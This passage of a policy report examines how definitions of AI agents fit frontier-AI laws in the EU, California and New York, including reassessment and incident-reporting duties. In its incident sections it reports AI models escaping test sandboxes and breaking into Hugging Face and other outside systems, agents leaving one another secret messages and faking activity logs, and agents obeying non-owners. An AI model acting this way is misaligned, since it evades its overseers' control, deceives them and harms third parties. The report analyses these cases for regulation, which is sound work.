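- a coding agent that asks a person to approve each command
- the same coding agent working alone overnight
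- a group in which one agent divides a software project among three others and combines their work

An agent presumably has a goal, but requiring one excludes almost nothing, since even the thermostat has one. Who sets the goal matters more. Singapore refers to the user's goal, while Google Cloud expects the system to set goals itself. The coding agent fits both descriptions, because the user asks for a working program and the agent sets itself the goal of first finding out why a test fails. A definition that required the goal to come from the user would leave out an agent that regulators would especially want to cover, one that had started to pursue something nobody asked for.

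Planning distinguishes the coding agent from the thermostat and the insurer's workflow. A system must plan to be an agent in the newer sense, if planning means only choosing the next step based on the last result. An agent might never write out a plan, and a developer could easily avoid a definition that required a written one. But whether a system plans is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A program that pays invoices in a fixed sequence can send as much money to a fraudster as an agent can.

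An agent also needs some way to act, such as a software tool or a robot's motors. The chatbot is hard to classify because it only reads. Singapore's examples count searching the web as an action, but Inria's approach probably doesn't. A search also sends information out, which complicates Inria's distinction between reading and acting. The distinction is attractive because a system that can't change anything seems much safer, but a chatbot with access to someone's medical records could put a diagnosis in its search query and so disclose it to another company.

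Persistence can mean working for a long time or remembering things between sessions, and an AI system needs neither to count as an agent. A coding agent can delete a company's database within two minutes of starting, with no memory of earlier sessions. An agent does need to take more than one step, because otherwise the term would cover any model that had ever called a tool. Longer runs give an agent more opportunities to make mistakes and build on them, so persistence is better used as a measure of risk than as a condition for being an agent.

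If limited supervision were necessary, the coding agent would stop being an agent whenever its user turned on the approval setting, even though the model, tools and loop stayed the same. Developers could also avoid the definition by adding an approval button, knowing that many users would soon click it without reading the command. Wording based on what a system *can* do avoids this problem. According to PPC Land, the developer survey behind the OECD's adoption figures, which had more than 49,000 responses, defined agents as software that "can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention". The coding agent meets that definition whether or not the user has turned approval on.

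Some definitions of agentic AI add a sixth condition, that there be several agents. Groups of agents do create special dangers. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren cites a warning in Singapore's framework that one agent's mistakes can quickly spread to others. Nugteren also describes how algorithms once briefly erased almost $1 trillion in market value within minutes, although no individual system had malfunctioned. But the number of agents is an unstable boundary, because some coding agents can start other agents to handle parts of a job. The overnight agent could therefore meet the OECD's definition of agentic AI for an hour and then stop meeting it, without its user knowing.

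The table applies five definitions, two of them from the OECD, to the examples. The results are interpretations, since none of the definitions was written for these exact cases.

| Example | ISO/IEC 22989 | Singapore: agent | Anthropic: agent | OECD: AI agent | OECD: agentic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Arguably | No | No | Probably not, since it doesn't infer anything | No |
| Chatbot with web search | Yes | If it takes several steps | If the model directs its own searches | Arguably | No |
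| Coding agent that asks first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coding agent alone overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not unless it starts other agents |
| Group of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each of them | Yes |

The newer sense of the word still requires three things: a goal, a model that chooses its own steps, and a way to act on something outside itself. Both versions of the coding agent meet these conditions, as does the group. If searching counts as acting, the chatbot meets them when it decides what to look up and when to stop, but not when its software runs one search for every question.

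### Grading autonomy

A yes-or-no definition treats the two coding agents alike, although most people would worry more about the one that works alone. A scale can separate them. The OECD's paper describes four levels of "action autonomy", which PPC Land summarises:

- *No action*: the system recommends, and only a person decides whether to act.
- *Low*: the system proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.
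- *Medium*: the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.
- *High*: the system acts without any human involvement.

The coding agent is at the low level when it asks before acting. When it runs overnight, it is at the high level, or at medium if someone is watching and could stop it. The chatbot is harder to place because it only advises its user about trains, which suggests the lowest level, but searches without asking, which suggests the highest.

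The thermostat is at the high level, above the first coding agent, because nobody approves its decisions. The OECD distinguishes autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, which involves forming goals, reasoning over long periods and adapting a strategy. By these definitions, the thermostat has a lot of autonomy but no agency. A regulator that used the four levels would therefore first need to define an agent in a way that excludes thermostats.

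Other scales measure different things. One from Hugging Face, described by Darous, is based on how much of the process the model controls. Its first level begins when the model's output can direct a sequence of actions, and its highest includes coordinating several agents. CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, has five levels, from software that follows predefined rules to software that completes a whole task without human involvement in the intermediate decisions. As with the AI companies' capability levels, readers need to know which scale a number such as "Level 3" comes from to interpret it.

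Osmond and Jego reject scales altogether, calling them a "fallacy". They argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in its structure, because the software either runs the model in a loop with tools or doesn't. This distinction works fairly well for deciding what an agent is, but not for deciding how closely to watch one, since the two coding agents have the same loop. They also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the resulting action. A developer can require confirmation for every command, for a few dangerous ones or for none, so autonomy as they describe it comes in degrees.

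Laws need a yes-or-no definition so that companies know whether they have to comply. A scale of autonomy can then determine how much they have to do. But an agent's level of autonomy often depends on the user's settings and can differ from one action to the next. A coding agent might read files freely, ask before installing software and have no permission to delete anything. A single grade for the whole product would hide those differences, so a regulator would learn more from a list of what the agent may do without asking.

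## How rules for models apply to agents

Laws on frontier AI classify models, mainly by the computation that developers used to train them. But a change to the software around a model can make an agent more dangerous while the model stays the same. Osmond and Jego argue that regulators should therefore look at the tools, permissions and loops that turn a model into an agent. The case for a mismatch has two premises:

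1. Frontier laws apply to a model and depend on its training.
2. What an agent can do also depends on its tools, its permissions, its scaffolding and the computation it uses while it works.

If both are true, two systems built on one model can differ greatly in danger while the law treats them alike.

### How well the argument holds

The first premise is true of California, New York and Illinois, where training compute decides whether a foundation model is a frontier model. It is only partly true of the EU. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and it has confirmed that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when it does. The AI Act also has separate rules for AI systems.

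A simple calculation supports the second premise. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 10% of its attempts. If the scaffolding lets it try 50 times, and a tool shows it which attempt worked, its chance of success is

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%

The model's training compute hasn't changed. The real gain would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes across attempts, but it could still be large.

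An agent's permissions determine how much damage its mistakes can do, without changing how capable the model is. An agent that misunderstands an instruction might spoil one file on a programmer's laptop, or delete a company's customer database if it has the password. AI companies also treat permissions as a safety measure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access, permissions and sandboxing (the isolation of running software) across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during internal cyber tests.

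Under the state laws, therefore, a model's developer has the same duties whether a company uses the model only to suggest changes to code or gives it administrator access to its servers. The company using the model has no duties under these laws in either case.

Defenders of these laws can reply that the model is still the main source of an agent's ability. A weak model will probably fail at a hard task however good its scaffolding is, and a better model improves every agent built on it. The model is also the easiest place to intervene, because only a few companies train frontier models while thousands build agents.

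This reply is good for harms that require rare skill, such as designing a pathogen, but weaker for harms that mainly require access. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow the instruction. The agent's software should instead give it no way to delete them, and usually only the company that builds or runs the agent can arrange that. They cite a study in which researchers attacked working agents that had email, persistent memory and access to a command line. The agents took destructive actions and followed instructions from people who weren't their owners. Rules for models can't easily prevent that kind of failure, so a legislature that wants to prevent both kinds of harm probably needs rules for both models and systems.

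### A coding agent under the EU AI Act

A startup might buy access to a leading company's model, which the EU classifies as having systemic risk, and build a coding agent on it. The agent would write code, run tests and release new versions of software for the startup's customers.

The AI Act never mentions agents, but the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) covers an agent that works with some autonomy, adjusts to feedback, and affects a virtual environment by changing files. Nannini and colleagues think the omission was deliberate, because a definition based on what systems do doesn't need rewriting for each new design.

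The agent may also be a general-purpose AI system. A coding agent that can run any command could also analyse sales figures or sort job applications, and the startup can't foresee everything its customers will try. Nannini and colleagues advise such companies to rule out sensitive uses through contract terms and technical restrictions, or to design for the strictest rules that might apply.

Whether the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to an agent depends on what people use it for. An agent that writes code for an online shop is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if a customer uses it to rank applicants for a programming job, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment. Under Article 25, a customer that changes the agent's purpose in this way takes on the duties of its provider.

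The EU therefore distinguishes between systems built on the same model, but not by how much power they have. An agent with full control of the shop's servers can fall outside the high-risk rules, while a simple program that ranks CVs falls within them. The high-risk list protects people affected by decisions about their jobs, credit or education, but it covers few of the dangers that come from an agent's permissions. Critical infrastructure is the main exception, so an agent that repairs a power company's computer systems could be high-risk.

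The startup has some duties even if its agent is not high-risk. It must not build an agent that manipulates people in ways the Act prohibits. Since August 2026 it must also ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission (2026) named agents alongside chatbots when it published guidelines on these transparency rules, and the final guidelines include wording specifically for agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Nannini and colleagues think the duty extends beyond the agent's user, for example to someone the agent emails. Other EU laws may also apply, such as the Cyber Resilience Act if the agent's code goes into products with digital components.

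### The duties of the model's developer

The company that trained the model has separate duties, which it can meet by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code's safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but developers who sign it agree to consider the software that others may build the model into and the computing power available when the model runs. The code counts versions of a model with different tools as the same model. It lists possible sources of risk, including the ability to act autonomously, long-term planning, access to tools, little human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

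The most useful provision for agents requires a developer to test the model with scaffolding and tools equivalent to those it expects people to use, including any it knows people already use with similar models. Coding agents are common, so the developer has to test the model as a coding agent. Its testing must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model.

However, the developer doesn't have to test the startup's product. If the startup gives its agent an unusual tool, such as control of a payment system, the developer may never learn of it. The startup would know, but it has no duty to assess systemic risk.

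The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". It has sought outside help evaluating their safety and security, and it could issue more specific guidance later.

European standards could fill in some of the detail, but only for high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues examined the drafts as they stood in January 2026 and found that none used "agent" as a legal category. The risk management draft would have companies consider how autonomous a system is. The cybersecurity draft covers limiting a system's permissions and gives the example of an email assistant that needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. Most of the drafts were still confidential, so the researchers could describe their scope but not their exact requirements. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

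Nannini and colleagues also concluded that companies could not lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour drifted in ways they couldn't trace, because they couldn't show that it still met the requirements. They called this "the current legal position" in April 2026, but it is no longer current because the July amendment delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

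### Agents that cause harm during testing

The Act's reach is least certain when an agent causes harm before its model is on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a case Google disclosed in September 2026, in which a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act as "product legislation", built on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Measures such as withdrawal and recall are hard to apply to a product that has not been released.

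The duty to report incidents probably applies earlier. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about models that escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. If the report was compulsory, the Act's duty to report already covered models in testing. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

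Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem. If the AI Office imposed such limits, it would be using its powers over models to control an agent's tools.

### The same agent in California

The startup has no duties under California's Senate Bill 53 because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The leading company does have duties if it trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines deploying a model to include making it available for "combination with other software", so selling the startup access to the model counts as deployment, and the company must publish its report on the model. The law doesn't specifically require the company to test the model with tools.

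The law's definition of an AI model mentions autonomy but excludes no model on that basis, because a model only has to vary "in its level of autonomy". Autonomy matters more for cyberattacks, which the law counts as catastrophic only if no person meaningfully oversees the model. If the coding agent's user approved every command in an attack without reading any, the company could argue that a person was supervising, and the state could reply that this supervision wasn't meaningful.

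The law excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute. This exclusion protects a developer when, for example, a faulty tool deletes data by itself. It gives much less protection when the model chose the command, as it does in most agents.

California's rules are better suited to agents that a large developer uses itself. The developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively internally. A leading company's own coding agent could therefore receive more scrutiny than the startup's, even if the startup's agent used the same model and had wider permissions.

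### NIST's guidance and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* covers AI systems, so a company that follows it would assess the whole coding agent, including its tools. But the framework is voluntary and has no separate provisions for agents. It relies on testing, and testers can run an agent a thousand times and count how often it does something forbidden. They can also check its permissions without running it. Osmond and Jego therefore go too far when they argue that testing doesn't work for agents because an agent may take a different path every time it runs. But testers can't test every path, so checking permissions matters most for rare but disastrous actions.

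ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor can certify that the startup has suitable processes, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular agent is safe. Following the standard also doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The standard has organisations assess the effects of their AI on individuals and society as well, so Nannini and colleagues exaggerate the contrast when they object that it manages risks to the organisation while the Act addresses risks to other people.

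A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on those assessments. According to Nannini and colleagues, it works well for one agent but has no method for assessing a group of agents. If a main agent hands part of a job to a second agent, an assessment of the main agent might leave out people affected only by the second agent.

### What AI companies test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to covering agents in their own right. The April 2025 version, which the company was rewriting by August 2026, covers agentic systems separately from models, including agentic systems for internal use. OpenAI can therefore assess an agent even if it has already approved the underlying model.

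In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, including those of California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages risks from models that the AI Act covers, and notes that the *Preparedness Framework* can go beyond the law. Whether California could enforce OpenAI's promise about internal agents may therefore depend on whether that promise is also in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

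Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly test models with scaffolding, and don't promise a separate assessment of every finished product. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Anthropic varied the computation available to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests. In some weapons tests, for example, Anthropic counted the model as successful if any of five attempts worked. Under its framework, Google DeepMind has aimed to give models suitable scaffolding so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with them.

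Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is a partial exception, because it depends on what a system has access to and how heavily people rely on it.

Testing a model with good scaffolding is efficient because one set of tests covers many products. But the accuracy of the results depends on how well the testers guess what others will build. If someone finds much better scaffolding six months later, the original tests will have underestimated what the model can do. Testing finished products avoids this guesswork, but each product needs its own tests.

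### When new tools or more agents require a new assessment

The EU's code of practice has the clearest trigger for reassessing a model. A developer must do so if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. The European Commission's examples include "access to additional tools", more computation at the time of use, and material changes in how products use the model. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The code counts other AI systems as tools, so letting a model direct 20 more agents could also require a new assessment.

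This duty belongs to the model's developer. If the startup adds the 20 agents, the developer has to act only once it learns of the change and finds it material. The startup doesn't become the provider of a new model, because that test depends on training compute and adding tools uses none.

A high-risk system needs a new assessment if adding a tool is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not foresee the change in its original assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Nannini and colleagues consider it normal behaviour for an agent to choose from a list of tools that its provider has already documented and tested. An agent that ranks job applicants could therefore start using a calendar on that list without a new assessment. Connecting the agent to applicants' social media accounts would probably require one if the provider had never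 considered this. The hardest case is an agent that combines permitted tools to do something nobody expected, because nobody modified it at any single moment. The coding agent is not high-risk, so it has no such assessment to repeat.

California requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies. The phrase most naturally refers to further training. Since the law defines an AI model as a kind of system, someone could argue that adding tools also modifies the model, but a developer that disagrees can exclude new tools in its framework.

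| Text | When new tools or agents lead to a new assessment | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | When they undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk | The model's developer |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | When the original assessment did not foresee them and they affect compliance or purpose | The system's provider |
| AI Act, other systems | No such assessment to repeat | Nobody |
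| California Senate Bill 53 | When they make the model a "substantially modified version" | The model's developer |
| NIST framework | No duty | Each organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | When the change is significant | Each organisation |
| OpenAI | Possible, since the framework covers agentic systems separately | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Possible, if wider access makes the system meet the sabotage threshold | Anthropic |

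Tests that depend on a "material", "significant" or "substantial" change can miss a series of small ones. A company might let its coding agent read files, then edit them, then use the internet, and then use the password for the company's servers. Each step could seem minor, even though the final agent is far more dangerous than the first. The code of practice partly addresses this by requiring developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the models' abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed or another exception applies. The startup has no similar deadline for its agent.

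## Where the definitions leave gaps and where they overlap

A regulatory gap exists when no binding rule on advanced AI applies to a system that is as dangerous as those the law covers. Spam filters fall outside all the frontier laws, but this isn't a gap because leaving them out does no harm. Company promises and voluntary government programmes don't close a gap, since a developer can drop out of them. A gap can also exist in one place and not another. For example, a developer may have to assess a model's risks before selling it in Paris but not in San Francisco.

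Double-counting is the opposite problem, and it can mean any of three things:

- one model triggers similar duties under several laws
- regulators attribute one body of computation to two companies
- a company enters one risk under two thresholds

Overlapping definitions can duplicate duties, which takes time and money, and can also count the same computation more than once, which can mislead people about how much was done. On the broad reading of California's law, a retailer that fine-tunes an open-weight model counts all of the model's original training compute toward its own total. If ten retailers each added 10^24 operations to a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26, the totals for the developer and the retailers would add up to about 1.7 × 10^27 operations, although their chips had performed only 1.6 × 10^26. Anyone who used those totals to estimate the industry's computing would overestimate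 it by a factor of about ten. The totals are less misleading as a guide to the models' abilities, because all eleven models have the abilities that came from the original run. The EU mostly avoids the problem by counting only the modifier's own compute when it decides whether the modifier is responsible for a new model.

The same risk can easily fit two thresholds. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid is an example of both cyber offence and loss of control, which the EU's code of practice lists separately. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by its model at 0.4% and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 0.3%, and 0.2% is the chance of an event that is both. The chance of a catastrophe of either kind is

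0.4% + 0.3% − 0.2% = 0.5%

A company that added the two figures would get 0.7%. Listing the scenario under both headings does no harm if the aim is to make sure that somebody works on it, and it prevents two teams from each leaving it to the other. It counts the scenario twice only if someone adds up the entries, which none of the frontier laws requires.

### Five systems under five sets of rules

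The table shows which rules would apply to five invented systems. Each system's developer has revenue above $500 million, and every system except the internal model is sold in the EU, California and New York. The company framework in the last column covers a developer's most capable models, whatever their training compute, and has thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.

| System | EU AI Act | California Senate Bill 53 | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Order 14409 (voluntary) | Typical company framework |
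|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model at 6 × 10^25 operations with leading cyber skills | Yes | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Biological-sequence model at 2 × 10^24 | Probably not | No | No | No | Uncertain |
| Product running many agents on a model below 10^26 | Partly | No | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Model at 3 × 10^26 used only inside its developer | Uncertain | Yes | Probably | Uncertain | Yes |
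| Public model at 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if its cyber skills are strong enough | Yes |

The closed model is six times over the EU's threshold. Its developer could ask for an exception but would be unlikely to get one for a model with leading capabilities. No binding frontier law in the United States applies to the model. The National Security Agency could designate it under Order 14409 and probably would, since the reported framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks. However, the agency's threshold is secret, and the developer could decline to take part. Such models probably exist already, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This gap in US law matters less if the developer also has a larger model, because it will then have a safety framework and people to run it. But California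 doesn't require the developer to apply that framework to the smaller model.

The biological model could have 40 billion parameters and train on a little over 8 trillion tokens of DNA. President Biden's revoked order would have covered it, since its 2 × 10^24 training operations are 20 times the order's threshold for models trained on biological sequences. No law in the table has a similar threshold. The EU's criteria for designating models include biological sequences as a type of input and output, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. A model that produces only DNA sequences is probably too narrow to qualify. A company's framework might have a suitable weapons threshold, but a university or small biotechnology firm that trained such a model might have no framework.

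Whether this is a true gap depends on how dangerous the model is, which can't be determined from its compute. It couldn't coach a beginner through laboratory work, as a chatbot might, so it would mainly help people who already had considerable skill. If it helped them design a pathogen they couldn't otherwise have made, it would be at least as dangerous as many models the laws cover.

If the model underlying the product with many agents took more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer has the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties, while the company that sells the product has only the Act's duties for AI systems. California and New York impose no duties, because the model is below 10^26 operations and running 700 copies adds no training compute. Order 14409 refers to models, but testers might measure a model's cyber skills by letting several agents work together. A company framework is most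 likely to cover the product if the same company trained the model and built the product.

The EU's own texts conflict on whether the AI Act covers models used only internally. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the Act essentially applies to models on the EU market, and that its application to internal models is less certain. Recital 97 suggests that the duties do apply, because its exemption for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission also considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run. A developer that never planned to sell the model in Europe would have the strongest argument for exemption.

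California's law is clearer, because the risk summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services cover internal use, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, a copy of Senate Bill 53. However, LawAI notes that the law only requires summaries of the assessments a developer chooses to do, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. New York's law requires some connection to the state, so it might exclude an internal model if all the staff and computers involved were elsewhere. Order 14409 mainly provides for government access before a release, so it is poorly suited to models that developers never intend to release.

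The public model is over every compute threshold, and only Order 14409 leaves any doubt.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved a large group of agents and a model that OpenAI used only internally, two of the cases that the laws handle worst. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models were in an isolated environment whose only route to the outside was a service that fetched software. They found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to get onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to their test.

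About 700 agents took part. According to LawAI, an internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release was mostly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI released Sol to the public on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident and published an account of it. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's Senate Bill 53, according to Mission Local.

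People disagree about which part of the law was responsible. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed its reliance on a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but LawAI notes that public information doesn't show whether the internal model was above or below it. The law's definition of an incident is a better documented cause, since most of its categories require an injury or a catastrophe. The break-in caused neither, so it would have fallen outside those categories even if the model had exceeded the threshold.

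The exception is deception by a model, and OpenAI's agents deceived the company by leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their activity logs. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so the company could arguably have owed the state a report, although KQED writes that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. The state would have had to show that one of the deceptive models was above 10^26 operations and that the behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI doubts that a developer can judge the second point with confidence.

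*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or under evaluation. The request implies another explanation, that the stage of development was the obstacle, although the law already covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

Changing only one part of the law would therefore not be enough. If California lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 but kept the injury test, a similar break-in would still usually go unreported. If it dropped the injury test but kept the threshold, the developer would have to report only if a model involved was above 10^26. According to LawAI, Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 asked for a new definition of a reportable incident that would cover this kind of loss of control. The state's November 2026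 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further. According to the Governor's summary, its proposals include wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would deal with either explanation.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have covered the incident if the governor hadn't vetoed it. He may be right, since more things could trigger that bill's duties. But its final version also required more than 10^26 operations, so his claim depends on the same unknown number.

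The incident also defeated the purpose of Senate Bill 53. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to manage their own risks and is supposed to give the government evidence for later policy. In July the evidence became public because OpenAI chose to publish it. An Office of Emergency Services spokesperson defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to exclude an ordinary data breach at an AI company, but a weak one to exclude a break-in that the company's own models carried out.

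Criminal law may still apply. LawAI sees an arguable case under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but courts would first have to resolve difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility.

### Why the EU received a report

The EU's rules covered the incident better, but not as clearly as OpenAI's report to the AI Office might suggest. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, because lawmakers wrote that definition before they added the rules for models. An incident has to lead to one of the following:

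- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI thinks only harm to property could plausibly fit the Hugging Face case, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI might not have had to report.

The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither text is binding, and both leave some doubt about whether a breach counts when the model is the attacker rather than the target. LawAI argues that it does. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment, so they must allow for a model that acts by itself. The code also requires a report when a model's involvement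 leads to a breach "directly or indirectly".

OpenAI didn't intend to put the internal model on the market, which raises another problem. The Act probably covered the incident because Sol was involved, and a useful report then had to describe every model that played a large part. If only internal models had carried out the break-in, it might have gone unreported.

OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded the software service RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may partly explain why. So the EU's wider definition did not guarantee that OpenAI would report the incident. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

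### Reporting one incident to several regulators

The developer of the public model at 3 × 10^26 has the opposite problem, because it may have to report one incident several times. From January 2027, these are the main deadlines for its first report:

| Rule | What the developer has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Theft of weights or loss of control that kills or injures; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
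| New York | Nearly the same list | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

Illinois, like New York, allows 72 hours.

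Suppose an agent built on this model escapes its operator's control and permanently disables the computers that run a hospital, and a patient dies. The developer finds out on March 1, 2027. If all three sets of rules cover the incident, the EU report is due on March 3, New York's on March 4 and California's on March 16. If other patients are still in danger, the developer has to alert the authorities in California by March 2.

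These deadlines differ but don't conflict, since a developer that meets the earliest one can use much of the same text for the others. According to LawAI, California requires little more than a brief account of what happened and when, why the developer has to report it and whether the model was being used internally. Further reports are optional. The EU code requires more, including updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and it states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

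Deciding when the reporting period begins can be harder. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover the incident, while the EU code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Under the EU code, OpenAI's five days would have begun only when it made that connection. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore have longer to report than one that monitors its agents closely.

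Reporting duties within the AI Act also overlap. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Article 55 sets a separate duty for models. Freshfields explains that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't deal with the Article 55 duty. Once the postponed high-risk rules apply, a company whose recruitment agent causes serious harm might have to file one report and the developer of the underlying model another. Having both reports could be useful, because the company that built the agent knows which tools and permissions it had, while the model's developer can find out whether other products are likely to fail in the same way.

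### What duplicate reporting costs

Duplicate incident reporting has put little burden on developers so far. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't taken effect, and none of the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 triggered California's law, according to Constantin. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The overlap is also recent. In July 2025, only China and the EU had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

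The standing duties probably cost more than the incident reports. The public model's developer must write a safety framework and a report on the model in each jurisdiction, register in New York and Illinois, and, from 2028, have a yearly audit in Illinois. But one document can serve several regulators, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does for California and the EU. If the duplicate work took five full-time employees at $300,000 each, it would cost $1.5 million a year, or 0.3% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million line. That is a real expense, but too small to make such a company stop building models. A startup would find it much harder to bear, so it matters that the American laws exempt smaller companies from most of these duties.

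To limit duplicate reporting, Senate Bill 53 (text on Counsel Stack) also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, so that a developer can follow those instead. The clause does not cover New York or EU rules, and no federal law yet requires such reports.

The duties could still conflict in purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that researchers have proposed reporting systems with different and sometimes conflicting goals. A regulator that wants developers to learn from one another's failures has to share the reports it receives, while one that wants developers to be candid may have to promise confidentiality. A developer that expects one regulator to pass its report to another will probably write for the stricter of the two. The AI Act allows EU regulators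 to share some information with American ones. California can pass reports to the federal government but can't send them to other developers with the same weakness. LawAI considers the state's power to share them with other states only arguable.

This secrecy could lead people to count the same incident more than once and misjudge the risk. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and publishes only a yearly summary. If New York and the EU also published totals without identifying the incidents, a researcher who added the three figures would count the hospital case three times. The regulators might not be able to remove the duplicates either if they couldn't compare reports.

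At present, though, missing reports distort the record of incidents far more than duplicates do. The Governor of California refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state's reporting law didn't cover the best-known of them, and the EU didn't receive a report on RubyGems. Researchers can correct for duplicates if regulators give them enough detail to match the reports, but they have no similar way to correct for break-ins that companies never disclosed. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many of those there have been.

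## Proposals for aligning the definitions

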